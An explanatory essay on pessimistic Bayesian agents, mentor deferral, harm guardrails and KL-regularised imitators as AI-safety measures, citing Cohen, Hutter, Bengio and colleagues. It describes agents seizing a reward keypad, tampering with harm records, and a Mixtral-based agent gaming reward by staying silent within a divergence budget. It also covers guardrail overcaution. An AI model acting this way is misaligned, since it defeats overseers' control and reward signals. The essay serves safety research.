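An imitator can't be expected to do better than the person it copies. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead studies an agent that pursues reward and can hand over control to a mentor. The agent ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps just enough of them to cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these hypotheses.

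Such an agent might never try anything new, so the mentor does the exploring. In each round, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its posteriors. The agent hands control to the mentor if the mentor's expected reward under these two hypotheses exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

The theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's behaviour are both in the class, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. The agent's expected reward then eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of handing over control tends to zero. The paper gives no rate for either. It also shows the agent can do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than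 half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event $E$ that a program can recognise within suitable limits on time and memory, such as the robot's first use of the teacher's keypad. The class then also contains a copy of the true world in which every reward is zero once $E$ has happened. Until $E$ happens, the copy and the true world make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights, $c_E$, never changes. If the agent keeps the copy, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by itself is at least

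$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the true world's starting weight. The designers don't have to define $E$ or even think of it.

A hypothesis of the same form kept AIXI away from the better lever under a dogmatic prior. Here, such a hypothesis protects against disasters, but it also discourages harmless novelties, such as the first basket with exactly seven mushrooms. The required caution is extreme. If $w$ is $2^{-1000}$, $c_E$ is $2^{-100}$ and the acceptable risk is 1 per cent, $\beta$ must be within about $2^{-1107}$ of 1.

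Pessimism might also help when a robot can't tell whether its goal is poison-free baskets or a 1 on the keypad. If it treats both goals as possible, a pessimistic robot has a reason to avoid seizing the keypad, because doing so scores badly under the first goal. Cohen and Hutter offer this as an informal argument and don't claim that it settles the matter.

### Putting a limit on the risk of harm

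A learner could also act as a guardrail that checks another system's proposed actions. In the version that Bengio and colleagues analyse, each hypothesis assigns a probability that an action will cause harm, and the guardrail uses the highest probability among the hypotheses it keeps. Suppose a robot proposes to sell a basket of mushrooms, and the guardrail refuses any action with an estimated risk above 5 per cent.

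| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability that the basket poisons someone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The weighted average is under 4 per cent, so a guardrail that used it would allow the sale. If the guardrail uses the imitator's rule for keeping hypotheses, with $\alpha = 0.05$, it keeps A and B, puts the risk at 20 per cent, and blocks the sale. With $\alpha = 0.005$, it also keeps C and puts the risk at 95 per cent.

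If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's estimate for any action. If the observations are independent draws from one source, the guardrail can eventually use the risk estimate from just the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and risk, which is B in the table. But nobody can say in advance how much data this simpler rule needs.

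Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten options, where any reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The true rewards followed one of 1,024 patterns, all in the class. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent, while with $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost everything and earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem guarantees something only for $\alpha$ below 1/1,024, where the guardrail was overcautious in this game. Limiting overcaution is the first open problem on the paper's list.

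The guardrail has an advantage when records of harm can be wrong. While the records are accurate, the hypotheses "harm has occurred" and "the record shows harm" fit the data equally well. A simplicity prior might favour the wrong one, but the guardrail only needs to keep both. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once the records are wrong, they become evidence against the first hypothesis. The inequality's guarantee covers only the process that actually produces the data, which for the mushroom teacher is the labeller, including any mistakes the labeller makes.

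### What can an adversarial hypothesis still do?

Taking the lowest probability limits what adversarial hypotheses can do. As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, simulated agents can lower an action's probability and make the imitator ask a question, but they can't make it take an action that the true hypothesis rules out. If they deviate at a crucial moment, the imitator asks before acting, and the answer is evidence against their hypothesis. An adversarial hypothesis could likewise make the guardrail refuse a safe action, but it couldn't make it approve a dangerous one.

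Keeping the true hypothesis, the intended source, is difficult. In the earlier invented figures, the simulated agents led the intended source by 230 bits. If they predict perfectly during training, the intended source has a weight of only about $2^{-230}$ after training. A threshold low enough to keep it, with a 1 per cent allowance for bad luck, is about $2^{-237}$. Hypotheses with exceptions that take 80 bits to specify have weights far above this threshold, so a person again has to label everything. If the designers assume that the intended source has a tenth of the weight, the learner drops it, and there may be no hypothesis left that disagrees with the adversarial one.

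The method also needs someone who can answer. In the example of the person who thinks for a year in a sealed room, people want the forecast because nobody knows the answer yet. The learner could detect the disagreement and withhold its forecast, but it couldn't resolve the disagreement.

### When the truth is missing

Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin and two biased hypotheses to show why their convergence result requires the true hypothesis to be in the class. Suppose an imitator considers only the hypotheses that heads has probability 1/3 and that it has probability 2/3, with $\alpha = 0.01$. While it keeps both, it chooses heads a third of the time, chooses tails a third of the time, and asks the remaining third, which is reasonably cautious. Once heads lead by seven, which is common in a long run of flips, it drops the 1/3 hypothesis. It then chooses heads two-thirds of the time and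 stops asking.

A universal class is less likely to omit the truth, but the versions a computer can run leave out some hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest using programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the data, which makes the imitator computable. This class would exclude a demonstrator whose behaviour takes longer to compute, and might exclude one who reacts to the imitator. They name realizability and the choice of $\alpha$ as the paper's main weaknesses. They consider it plausible that the imitator will be safe if the closest hypothesis in the class is, but don't prove this.

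An infra-Bayesian agent also plans for the worst case, and its hypotheses need to describe only parts of the world. Bengio and colleagues want something similar, and they list finding bounds that work with partial explanations as an open problem.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models often train an imitator to predict human text, then train it further for reward, penalising the resulting agent for departing from the original imitator. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average evidence, in bits, that the agent's actions give an observer that the agent, rather than the imitator, chose them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may not be safe if the imitator is a Bayesian with a universal prior.

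Training makes the imitator give reasonable probabilities to what the demonstrator does, but doesn't make it rule out everything the demonstrator would never do. Suppose the demonstrator never seizes the keypad, but the imitator gives this a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has infinite divergence from the demonstrator, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero.

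The main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. Let $U$ be the agent's goal, $h$ the history so far, $\xi$ the imitator, and $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time, such as the first snowfall. For any value $v$ below the best achievable, some policy $\pi$ achieves more than $v$ with a total divergence, in bits, of at most about

$$K(U)+K(E)+K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr)+d$$

where $d$ is a constant. For every program that predicts the demonstrator, another program makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then searches for a policy worth more than $v$. The extra instructions take as many bits as the formula gives. If that is 100 bits, at least $2^{-100}$ of the imitator's weight is on programs that pursue the goal after the first snowfall. The agent can then do the same for the rest of its life at a total cost of about 100 bits, even if no demonstrator would ever behave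 that way.

The bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. With more data, some of the simple events will already have happened, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument doesn't require simulated agents. The dangerous programs have little weight and would hardly affect an ordinary forecast, but an agent seeking reward has a reason to find them.

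In 2024 Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral as the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was also the imitator, and the agent had a fixed divergence budget for each conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of half the maximum. The agent used nearly all of its budget at the start, because once the silence was established, Mixtral predicted that it would continue. With 10 nats, the agent moved part of the way towards silence. That budget roughly allows behaviour that the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations, and the authors doubt that real teachers are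 silent even that often. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent of transcript comparisons.

The experiment supports the argument's claim that simple behaviour is easy to reach. It doesn't test the claim that the best ways of gaining reward are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the paper, still describe the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

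The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's divergence from an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis it is considering, and asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true hypothesis is among them, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays within a set divergence from the imitator therefore stays within the same divergence from the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator would never seize the keypad, the agent wouldn't either.

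When the paper appeared, nobody knew how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Several trained models could stand in for the hypotheses above the threshold, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the hypotheses that matter.
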